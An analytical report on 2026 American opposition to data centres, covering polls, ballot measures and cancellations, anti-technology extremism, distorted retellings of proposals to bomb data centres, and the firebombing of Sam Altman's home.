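American opponents of data centres have stopped many more of them than Iran's drones did, almost always by legal means. These opponents have quite different aims, though news reports often describe them as a single "backlash" against AI. Local opponents want to keep a particular building out of their area, or to make its owner pay for the power and water it uses. Critics of the AI industry object to its effects on jobs, wealth and political control, wherever the computers are. A very small number of anti-technology extremists want to bring down industrial society and accept sabotage as a means.

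Yudkowsky fits none of these descriptions, since he would worry just as much about a data centre that disturbed no neighbours and put nobody out of work.

### Bills, water and noise

Local opponents of data centres object mainly to higher utility bills, water use, noise, effects on property values and the loss of green space, according to Roytburg's *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house* (2026), which finds existential risk much less prominent. Heatmap Pro, a research service that follows these disputes, found water among the top concerns in more than 40% of contested projects. Pollution and race are also factors in the opposition. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from an xAI site.

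Opposition to local data centres grew quickly in 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026), 61% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July somewhat or strongly opposed building new data centres in their area, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. In the later survey, 14% supported construction, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed it.

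The Pew Research Center asked 10,548 adults more specific questions in July and August. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that 54% thought data centres "mostly bad" for the environment, up from 39% in January. Half thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38%, and 49% thought them mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life, up from 30%. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) adds that 60% would be uncomfortable with a new one in their area, and that people who live near a data centre hold much the same views as people who do not. Much of the opposition therefore probably comes from what people have read and heard rather than from living near one.

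A Heatmap Pro poll in August found a higher figure, with 75% of Americans opposed to a data centre near their home, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Question wording may explain part of the gap. About a quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed construction, and pushing such people to choose will increase the number of opponents recorded.

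### Ballots and cancelled projects

On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restriction in 40 of them, Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Of the 27 approved measures, only five were complete bans. Twelve were partial bans, three were six-month moratoriums, and the rest dealt with matters such as zoning, voter approval and financial guarantees.

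Mother Jones overstated the result when it wrote that voters everywhere else either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Nine of the 41 measures were not binding. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that many others apply only for a limited period or only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electrical demand. A 25-megawatt limit would still keep out the largest AI sites, which draw about 40 times as much.

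The score of 40 out of 41 is also weaker evidence of national opinion than it seems. About half the measures were in Ohio, and more than half began as citizens' initiatives, which people tend to start where they expect to win. In NBC's exit poll of voters in congressional races, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But the question combined AI and data centres, so the answers do not show how many voters had a local data centre in mind.

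Estimates of how much investment local opponents have stopped depend on what the researchers count. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* includes projects that opponents only delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the same group's figures for the second quarter. Heatmap Pro counts cancellations after sustained local opposition. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a much lower figure than Heatmap Pro for the third quarter.

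| Period in 2026 | Source of the figure | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| July to September | Heatmap Pro, in Random Lengths News | Cancelled | About $130 billion |
| July to September | McLaren | Halted | $64 billion |
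| January to September | Heatmap Pro, in Random Lengths News | Cancelled | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap Pro considers its total an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But some early proposals would have failed even without opposition.

Data centre construction has continued at close to record speed. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time*, which uses satellite images, finds that developers started work on 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter. That was 28% less than in the second quarter but 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-busiest month on record. The effect of the opposition may still grow, since nine states that together have 41% of the planned capacity now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause.

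### Hostility to AI itself

Critics of the AI industry want governments to regulate the companies, not just to move data centres elsewhere. Many also want protection from employers who use AI to replace workers or to threaten them with replacement. Employers cited AI in more than 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, more than 12 times as many as two years earlier, though Roytburg also quotes a bank economist who saw no effect yet on the economy as a whole. In a Gallup poll of Generation Z Americans, more than half used AI regularly, but about a third said it made them angry and nearly half said it made them afraid.

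The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the best evidence that this hostility differs from local opposition. While opposition to nearby data centres rose by 12 percentage points, the share of people who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years stayed at 39%, and the share who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Among people who never used AI, 54% expected a bad effect, compared with 29% of frequent users, but frequent users were about as likely to oppose local data centres.

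Data centres give critics of the AI industry something nearby to oppose. City Journal's *Inside the Left's Anti-Data Center Movement*, an unfriendly account in a conservative magazine, describes how activists who objected to immigration authorities' use of data came to see data centres as the physical form of surveillance. It quotes the socialist organiser Astra Taylor, who sees them as places where communities can "push back on the billionaire agenda". Neighbours and activists like Taylor can campaign together against the same building, although a developer who pays for new power lines may satisfy the neighbours without satisfying Taylor.

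Alex Hanna, a researcher whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks most people angry at AI are ordinary consumers who got something different from what the companies promised. She objects to grouping them with the much smaller number who fear extinction.

### Machine-breakers and anti-technology extremists

People who reject industrial technology often claim forerunners who had different aims. In March 1811 framework knitters, who made stockings by machine around Nottingham, began to smash some of their employers' knitting frames. They had worked with such frames for generations, but they objected to employers who cut pay, hired people without an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to produce cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

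tportal's *Mislili su da znaju sve opasnosti AI-a*, a Croatian article on radical opponents of AI, gives the more familiar explanation that these workers, the Luddites, saw machines as a threat to their jobs. That is truer of Yorkshire, where cloth finishers attacked machines that really did replace them. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and attacks continued at intervals until 1816.

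The novelist Samuel Butler went much further in "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving faster than people and would one day rule them, and concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". The letter was satire, but its idea that people should destroy machines before the machines surpass them is closer to Yudkowsky's fear than to anything the Luddites wanted.

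From 1980 to 1983, a French group called CLODO attacked the offices of computer companies around Toulouse. The name, French slang for a tramp, stood for a committee to "liquidate or hijack" computers. The members said in their statements that they worked in computing and that those in power used computers to keep files on people and control them. They damaged property but did not set out to kill anyone.

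Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. In a 35,000-word manifesto, which the Washington Post printed in 1995, he argued that the industrial system was beyond reform and that people should overthrow it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology violence, told a panel in July 2026 that an anti-technology extremist who ignored Kaczynski would be "like being a communist without dealing with Marx". He added, in The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026), that young people who know little of the bombings now share quotations from Kaczynski on social media.

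Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* identifies three main groups behind anti-technology violence: insurrectionary anarchists, who attack the state and its supports without waiting for a mass movement; eco-extremists, who fight on behalf of wild nature; and eco-fascists, who combine environmental and racial fears. The groups agree on little besides their opposition to technology. Lubrano's *Back to Basics* (2025) examines a 76-page issue of the anarchist magazine *325*, whose writers see advanced technology as a single "mega-machine" that enslaves people. A cap on a data centre's power demand would not satisfy someone who believes this. Lubrano told The National (2025) that extremists hope to speed up the system's collapse, and that they might exploit wider anger about jobs and energy to win followers on both the far left and the far right.

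Some recent attackers in Europe have named AI among their reasons. According to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026), the German group Vulkangruppe sabotaged a Tesla factory out of hostility to Elon Musk, whom it called a "techno-fascist". In January 2026 a letter in the group's name claimed an arson attack that left about 45,000 Berlin households without electricity. Its writers objected to fossil fuels and to the energy that AI consumes. elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico* reports that in April Italian police arrested a back-to-nature influencer in Rome on suspicion of planning Kaczynski-inspired attacks on technology. In September *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) described graffiti reading "Burn the Data Centers".

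Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, believes that AI is turning anti-technology extremism from an addition to other ideologies into a worldview of its own. The European cases only partly support this. Vulkangruppe had been committing sabotage for years before the AI boom, and its members could have justified the Berlin attack by their opposition to fossil fuels alone.

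### Offering Iran a target

After CNN published Mohsen Rezaei's threat against American-owned data centres in the Gulf, users of X replied by suggesting data centres in the United States as targets. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) describes many such posts. One user begged Iran to spare a particular building, then gave its address and size. Another asked whether Rezaei was planning to run for US office in 2028, and a third joked that he was "casually threatening to save humanity". IBTimes UK notes that nobody had verified the posters' identities, locations or intentions, and that reports had established no connection with the Iranian authorities or an actual attack.

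The posts seem to be dark humour, based on the absurdity of answering a planning dispute with a missile. The posters also had little reason to think that Rezaei would act on their suggestions. Landymore attributes the jokes to weariness with AI and war, and to the irony common online.

But people usually joke in public about things they expect others to tolerate, and few would have suggested the local hospital to Iran as a target. The replies suggest that some Americans no longer see a data centre as an ordinary building whose destruction would be a loss to the community, and to that extent it has become acceptable to talk publicly about destroying one. An address posted as a joke is also just as useful to a violent reader.

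None of the posters whom Landymore quotes argued that a danger justified an attack or tried to persuade anyone to carry one out, so they did not make what securitisation theory calls a securitising move. News sites also choose the most striking posts, and neither article counted them. The replies are fair evidence that data centres are unpopular, which the polls show better, but poor evidence that many Americans want anyone to bomb them. The Pew and Annenberg surveys do not settle whether they do, because they measure opposition to building data centres, not support for destroying them.

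### Does local opposition feed calls for force?

City Journal argues that the campaign against data centres draws ordinary Americans into left-wing activist groups and creates opportunities for "direct action" against vital infrastructure. Violence has occurred on the fringes of these disputes. Someone fired at an Indianapolis councillor's house and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 843 opposition groups and reports 142 protests on a single weekend in July. In a movement this large, a few people would probably turn violent even if the campaign had no effect on them, and elDiarioAR describes the wider reaction against AI as overwhelmingly non-violent.

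The claim is even weaker when applied to the use of force by governments. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes in March 2023 and Hendrycks and his co-authors published MAIM in March 2025, before most of the local disputes. Heatmap Pro counted 25 data centre cancellations in 2025, four times the number in 2024. Neither proposal addresses local grievances, since destroying a data centre abroad would not lower local electricity bills.

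Local opposition to data centres could indirectly make a strike more likely. Stokes considers the option of bombing China if the United States has fallen behind, and Americans who block data centres at home slightly increase the chance of that happening. Construction is still near its record level, so the effect so far must be small.

Ballots and moratoriums may make force less likely, because people who can stop a data centre by voting have little reason to attack it. About half the projects that met local resistance in 2026 were cancelled, according to Heatmap Pro. Most Luddites, by contrast, could not vote, and the law forbade them to form unions. Their attacks around Nottingham died down in early 1812, when knitters were petitioning Parliament to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected the resulting bill that summer, and frame-breaking later resumed. However, thousands of soldiers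 had also arrived and many employers had raised pay, so it is hard to know how much the petition contributed to the lull.

Several researchers favour this explanation. Abrams wants governments to answer legitimate concerns and limit their monitoring to signs of violent intent, and she criticises police for monitoring local opponents as a possible national security threat. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, also warns against "over-securitising" reasonable worries about technology. These are expert judgements, while City Journal's is a political one. Nobody appears to have compared violence in places that voted on data centres with violence in places that could not.

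Local votes are a limited outlet for opposition. They can keep out a data centre but cannot protect anyone's job from AI, and they mean nothing to an extremist who thinks reform is hopeless. They also work only if higher levels of government respect the results. State law already protects many approved projects from new local limits, as the National Law Review explains, and President Trump has said that communities which resist data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". If higher levels of government overrode the votes, extremists would find it easier to persuade people who had won legally that voting is useless.

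## How statements change as they are retold

Many people who dislike data centres have probably come across the idea of bombing them only in a headline or a post. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) studied more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that about three-quarters of shares came from people who had not opened the link. Headlines therefore matter a good deal, and in the debate about data centres they have often differed from the source on who would attack, where, and under what conditions.

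### Yudkowsky's airstrike in 2023

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Futurism's headline, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, was "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI". It leaves out the agreement, the country that defied it and the governments that would do the bombing. It also drops the word "rogue", so the target could be any data centre, and replaces being willing to bomb with calling for bombing.

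Futurism's article was better than its headline because it quoted the condition. But it also said, in its own words, that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", and it left out his call for "immediate multinational agreements". In a later article about his Bloomberg interview, Futurism wrote only that he had "previously called for bombing machine learning data centers".

VICE's headline, "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", is closer to the source than the article's opening, which wrongly described Yudkowsky as calling for nuclear threats. But he was comparing nuclear war with extinction, not with "Developing Advanced AI". To Yudkowsky, these are nearly the same thing. Readers who don't share his fear will think he prefers nuclear war to ordinary improvements in AI.

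VICE also quoted both of his passages on force in full, so anyone who read that far could correct the opening. But after correctly quoting him as writing "Frame nothing as a conflict between national interests", the article later put "anything but a conflict of national interests" in quotation marks as if he had written that.

Other headlines kept more of Yudkowsky's meaning. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* includes the qualifiers "rogue" and "may". DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* used his own words and added that he was calling for a ban on large GPU clusters.

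### From a scenario exercise to "Bomb Chinese data centers"

Stokes's report for CNAS reached most readers through the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, which covered the report and his remarks at the online event on 3 September. The blog *Quick Luddite Notes* reproduces the newspaper's headline and opening. Wilkins and TechRadar cited the newspaper, as did Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which also drew on Wilkins. A week later, the German technology site WinFuture published *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), or "Crazy proposal".

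The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor's entry on Stokes's report is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* and was written by software.

| Source | Wording | Change from the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, summary | "test when and how the United States might intervene" | None |
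| South China Morning Post, in *Quick Luddite Notes* | "US urged to consider military strikes" | Singles out the most extreme option |
| Wilkins | "It's Time To Consider Military Strikes" | Also makes the matter current |
| TechRadar | "Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI" | Considering an attack becomes carrying one out |
| WinFuture | The USA "should bomb" China's AGI data centres (translated) | As in TechRadar |
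| OECD | "US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes" | An author's option becomes an institution's proposal |

The first two retellings are fairly accurate, because Stokes did want the government to consider strikes in some circumstances. A headline that mentioned only a scenario exercise would have left out the most important thing in the report. The TechRadar and WinFuture headlines are wrong, because Stokes did not recommend that the United States bomb anything.

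Smaller changes also made the report sound more aggressive. Wilkins's article called the scenario exercise "readiness drills", which suggests soldiers practising an attack. Such an exercise is usually a discussion in which officials work through a hypothetical crisis. Wilkins wrote that the United States "could" try to sabotage a Chinese AGI, but TechRadar introduced the same quotation with "should". Both also said that the report treats AGI as inevitable, when Stokes only assumes it for the sake of argument.

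Wilkins also combined two of Stokes's statements. In the report, Stokes warned that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations with China. At the event, he said that "trying to think through the particulars of that" would be especially important. According to the South China Morning Post, he was talking about the intelligence that agencies would need. Wilkins put the second remark straight after the first, so "that" seems to refer to the bombing. Azernews attributed to the report a call for an intelligence review that Stokes made at the event, but it did quote his statement that bombing would be the most dangerous option.

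The OECD's entry is the most misleading about who was speaking. It describes the think tank itself as proposing strikes, although CNAS (2025) states in its publications that it takes no institutional positions and that the publications reflect only their authors' views. The entry also calls the proposal a "recommendation" that people had "widely criticized as reckless". The South China Morning Post had quoted one such critic, William Hartung, and the Chinese press was also hostile, so "widely" has some basis but not much. The entry correctly adds that nobody has attacked anything. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official views. Still, the software classed the report as an "AI Hazard", so a researcher who counts hazards in the monitor would include a think-tank paper.

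At least one reader made the opposite mistake. He found no mention of bombing in the report on CNAS's website and told others on a discussion site that the press had invented the quotations. The web page contains only the summary and introduction, which can mislead readers who take them for the whole report. Wilkins and TechRadar quoted different sentences about bombing from the full text, so it is very unlikely that the quotations were invented.

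### A threat in the Gulf moved to America

CNN reported from its interview with Mohsen Rezaei that he had threatened American companies' data centres "under construction in the region", but would act only if President Trump restarted the war. WSVN, a Miami television station, republished the interview as *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*. *Iran's Security Chief Threatens To Attack A.I. Data Centers*, from the celebrity news site TMZ, kept the condition but placed the data centres "in the United States".

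Rezaei's argument no longer makes sense after this change, because it depended on American companies building so much within Iran's reach. An attack on the American mainland would need weapons or agents that he did not mention.

Tehran Times' *Iran has identified key US economic targets across the region* gives TMZ's version a little support. In its account of the interview, Rezaei said that Iran would no longer accept geographical limits on its response to another attack. But he also said that Iran did not currently need to strike American territory, since so much American infrastructure was already in West Asia. He left open the possibility of striking American territory later, but did not name data centres in the United States as targets.

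IBTimes UK used the phrase "US Data Centres" in its headline, which is easy to misread because it can mean data centres that Americans own or data centres in America. The article's first sentence placed them in the region. The Russian state agency TASS avoided the ambiguity with its headline, *Iran to strike regional AI data centers if US resumes war*.

The reports also differed on how firm Rezaei's threat was. CNN said Iran "will target" the data centres, IBTimes UK said it "could", and Tehran Times listed them among potential targets. CNN paraphrased this part of the threat, so its readers could not check which verb was closest to his.

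### Why the conditions disappear

Lack of space, the usual excuse for a misleading headline, does little to explain these examples. AI Magazine kept the word "rogue" in a ten-word headline, while Futurism left it out of a thirteen-word one. TechRadar followed its claim about bombing with a ten-word joke, "nothing says 'competition breeds innovation' like blowing up your rivals", but left out the four-word condition "if China gets ahead".

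Editors have a commercial reason to prefer the harsher version. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) used tests in which the website Upworthy showed different readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of readers who clicked by about 2.3%. The effect is modest, and Upworthy specialised in attracting clicks, but a website that repeatedly picks the headline with more clicks will drift towards negative wording. Sundar and colleagues also found that people were more likely to share extreme political content without opening it.

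Opponents also benefit when a proposal is retold in a more extreme form. Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires and mocks fears about AI, turned the idea into an order in the title *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. He described it as a suggestion that "we start bombing data centers", which replaces governments enforcing a ban with an undefined "we" and drops the condition for bombing. An American call to bomb China is more useful to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, than a call to hold an exercise. Its editorial said that the CNAS report discussed "extreme measures", in quotation marks, but the phrase does not occur in the report's summary. The South China Morning Post had used it as its own description. The editorial also complained that the mainstream American media had mostly ignored the report.

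The people quoted share some of the responsibility for how their statements were retold. Yudkowsky put his condition in one half of a sentence and a complete, memorable instruction in the other, so anyone could quote the instruction alone. His appeal to Orwell shows that he chose blunt words on purpose. Stokes wrote that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and Futurism displayed those words under its headline. His conditions were harder to quote because they were spread across a hypothetical world and four phases. Rezaei was making a threat, so he had good reason to want people to repeat it.

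Experiments suggest that qualifications would disappear even without these motives. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier had people pass information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people altered them to fit what they already believed. Unlike these participants, journalists can go back to the source, but in September several retellings relied at least partly on other articles.

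Research on health news suggests that exaggeration can begin earlier, in the press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the studies they described and with the resulting news. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, but it suggests that careful publicity helps. Stokes's summary does not mention strikes at all, yet this did not help him much, perhaps because health studies rarely contain anything as quotable as a reference to bombing China.

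*The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (Ecker et al., 2014) found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred even after they had read the article. TechRadar's readers may therefore have remembered a demand to bomb China, even though the article quoted Stokes calling this the most dangerous option.

### "A call for violence"

In 2023, even people who had read Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about how to describe it. A critic commented under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy that Yudkowsky wanted governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes. Another commenter clarified, for people who had not read the article, that it "is not calling for any specific military strike right now". The critic edited the comment and asked whether the change helped.

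One reader on LessWrong worried that if people said Yudkowsky had advocated violence, others would imagine one country bombing data centres on its own. He thought that calling for states to be willing to use force was "just pretty different" from calling for violence, and that simple messages spread faster than nuanced ones. His opponent answered that states rarely go to war over breaches of arms treaties, and that such a strike would violate sovereignty in a way that had almost no precedent, so the idea deserved much more suspicion than a proposal for an ordinary law. The first reader replied that he was thinking of how nuclear and biological weapons are treated, which sometimes does involve invasion or the threat of it.

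The first reader is right that "call for violence" is misleading. A politician who supports NATO promises to go to war if someone attacks an ally, and nobody calls this a call for violence. In ordinary English, the phrase suggests that some unspecified person should attack now. It also groups Yudkowsky with people who urge a crowd to burn down a building, although he did not authorize private individuals to attack anything.

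NATO's promise of collective defence applies after an armed attack, while Yudkowsky's airstrike would come before one. "Enforcing a treaty", the description his defenders preferred, leaves out that he had in mind a country "outside the agreement", which might never have signed it. Yudkowsky has since written that calling for a law means calling for force, so he could hardly object to the word "force". A fair description would be that he wanted governments to ban the training of the most powerful AI and to be ready to bomb a data centre used to break the ban, even in a country that had never accepted it.

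## From public argument to private violence

The dispute over what counts as a call for violence became much more serious in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre. On 10 April someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and on 12 April someone in a passing car fired a shot near the same house. Nobody was hurt. Some commentators blamed people who warn of human extinction, but only the firebombing has a known connection to such warnings.

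### Altman's home and OpenAI's offices

Villalobos' *Criminal Complaint* (2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement in the federal case, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw the firebomb before dawn on 10 April and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. It alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break through the glass doors. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

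Most of the evidence of motive comes from a document that police found on him. According to Villalobos, he apparently wrote it himself, and one part discusses the danger of AI under a title that mentions "our impending extinction". In another part he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. The document also lists AI executives and investors.

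Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty on 5 May. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the alleged victims are Altman and a security guard, and the possible state sentence is 19 years to life. He also faces two federal charges, one for attempting to destroy property, which carries up to 20 years, and one for possessing the device, which carries up to 10.

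Neither federal charge is a terrorism offence. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that its purpose was to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press reported the promise without the condition, much as headlines had left out the condition in Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal.

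The defence and prosecution disagree about the state of mind of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. His state public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a "property crime, at best" at his first hearing, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*. She attributed the attack to a mental health crisis. In Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), she described him as someone who had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw a man who "understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*.

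Later hearings have weakened Jenkins's claim about the evidence. Ward told the bail hearing in May that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody as a danger to the public. In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that his lawyers were not seeking diversion for the time being and now say he was suffering from acute psychosis. A diagnosis does not settle whether illness caused the attack, and prosecutors say he planned it for weeks.

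As of July, no court had decided any of this. The judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

Police have also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

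### The two shootings

Even less is known about the shot near Altman's home. Police arrested a man and a woman on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly and does not imply that they aimed at anyone. SFist's *Two Arrested In Shooting Near Sam Altman’s Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) gives no motive, and police had not confirmed any connection with the firebombing when The Federal published *Gunfire near OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*. Counting this as an attack on AI would be a guess.

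Someone fired at the front door of Ron Gibson, a Democratic councillor in Indianapolis, shortly before one in the morning, while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026) reports about 13 shots, while Gibson said there were at least 15 in WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. The attacker, whose identity is unknown, left a note reading "No data centers".

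Days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood polluted by earlier industry, had protested against the project for months, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. Gibson had spoken in favour of it. The note therefore suggests a local grievance rather than fear of superintelligence, although police did not announce a motive. They called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. Police had not publicly identified a suspect when IBTimes UK reported the case in *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot*.

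### Who shares the blame?

Hours after the firebombing, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their child in the hope of dissuading the next attacker. At first he connected the attack with a critical profile of him in the New Yorker, which he called "incendiary", and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He later withdrew "incendiary" as a "bad word choice" after a "tough day", according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). He did not necessarily stop suspecting that the article had contributed to the attack.

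The dates count against that suspicion. The New Yorker published the profile on 6 April, the same day Moreno-Gama checked into a San Francisco hotel, according to police records described by Maxwell. If he had been planning for weeks, as prosecutors say, he began before the profile was published.

Altman also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he did not single out warnings of extinction. In the same post he called fear and anxiety about AI "justified".

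Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues in Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that young, anxious people looking for a purpose "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". She says Yudkowsky keeps insisting that extinction is imminent. She also points to Holly Elmore, leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, who urges activists in a 2024 documentary to understand how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but objects that talk of imminent doom raises the stakes until some listener feels obliged to act.

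Moreno-Gama's writings fit this account. About two years before the attack, he joined the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. Weiss-Blatt found that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" there, after the revolt against machines in *Dune* that the LessWrong reader had joked about in 2023. In December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Between January and March he published six long essays online, and in one he praised a "warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas.

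Weiss-Blatt's second case is closer to the movement because it involves an organiser rather than an anonymous reader who might only have passed through a public forum. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI, another campaign group, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. The threat and the assault are allegations, and no attack on OpenAI followed.

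PauseAI replied that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, and a moderator had warned him about one that was ambiguous. Stop AI said he had joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. These replies show that the groups did not encourage him, but they do not address Weiss-Blatt's claim about the effect of frightening language on an audience, which does not depend on membership.

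Mauro Lubrano, who researches anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that groups that want to regulate or pause technology are distinct from those that want to destroy it violently. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, but warns that ignoring their concerns can cause resentment and, in a few people, more extreme behaviour. PauseAI likewise argues that frightened people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet.

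Yudkowsky replies in principle that he is asking for lawful force, which people can avoid by obeying a known rule, whereas the victim of a private attack has no such option. This is a good answer to the charge that he advocates private attacks. It does not answer Weiss-Blatt's separate charge, because a reader can accept Yudkowsky's diagnosis and ignore his remedy.

If frightening language is to blame, it came from AI executives as well as campaigners. According to SFist, Moreno-Gama also cited Elon Musk's warnings about AI and allegations about Altman's character. Altman signed the 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who holds Yudkowsky responsible for what a reader concluded from such warnings would have to explain why the heads of AI companies are not responsible too.

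### What experiments say about violent language

The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe tested a milder version of the claim before the 2010 American elections. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), he reports two nationally representative survey experiments and one local experiment. He randomly assigned people to see political advertisements with either mild fighting metaphors or neutral wording, then asked about their support for violence against political authority. The metaphors increased support among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. In all three experiments, these people were also more likely to support violence in the first place.

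This makes Weiss-Blatt's claim somewhat plausible, since it suggests that the same words can affect a susceptible minority while leaving most people unmoved. But the susceptible people in Kalmoe's experiments were aggressive, while those Weiss-Blatt describes are anxious, and anxiety could just as well lead someone to withdraw. The advertisements also contained combat metaphors, which a warning of extinction may not. And Kalmoe measured how people answered a questionnaire soon after seeing an advertisement, which is very different from travelling to another state to attack someone.

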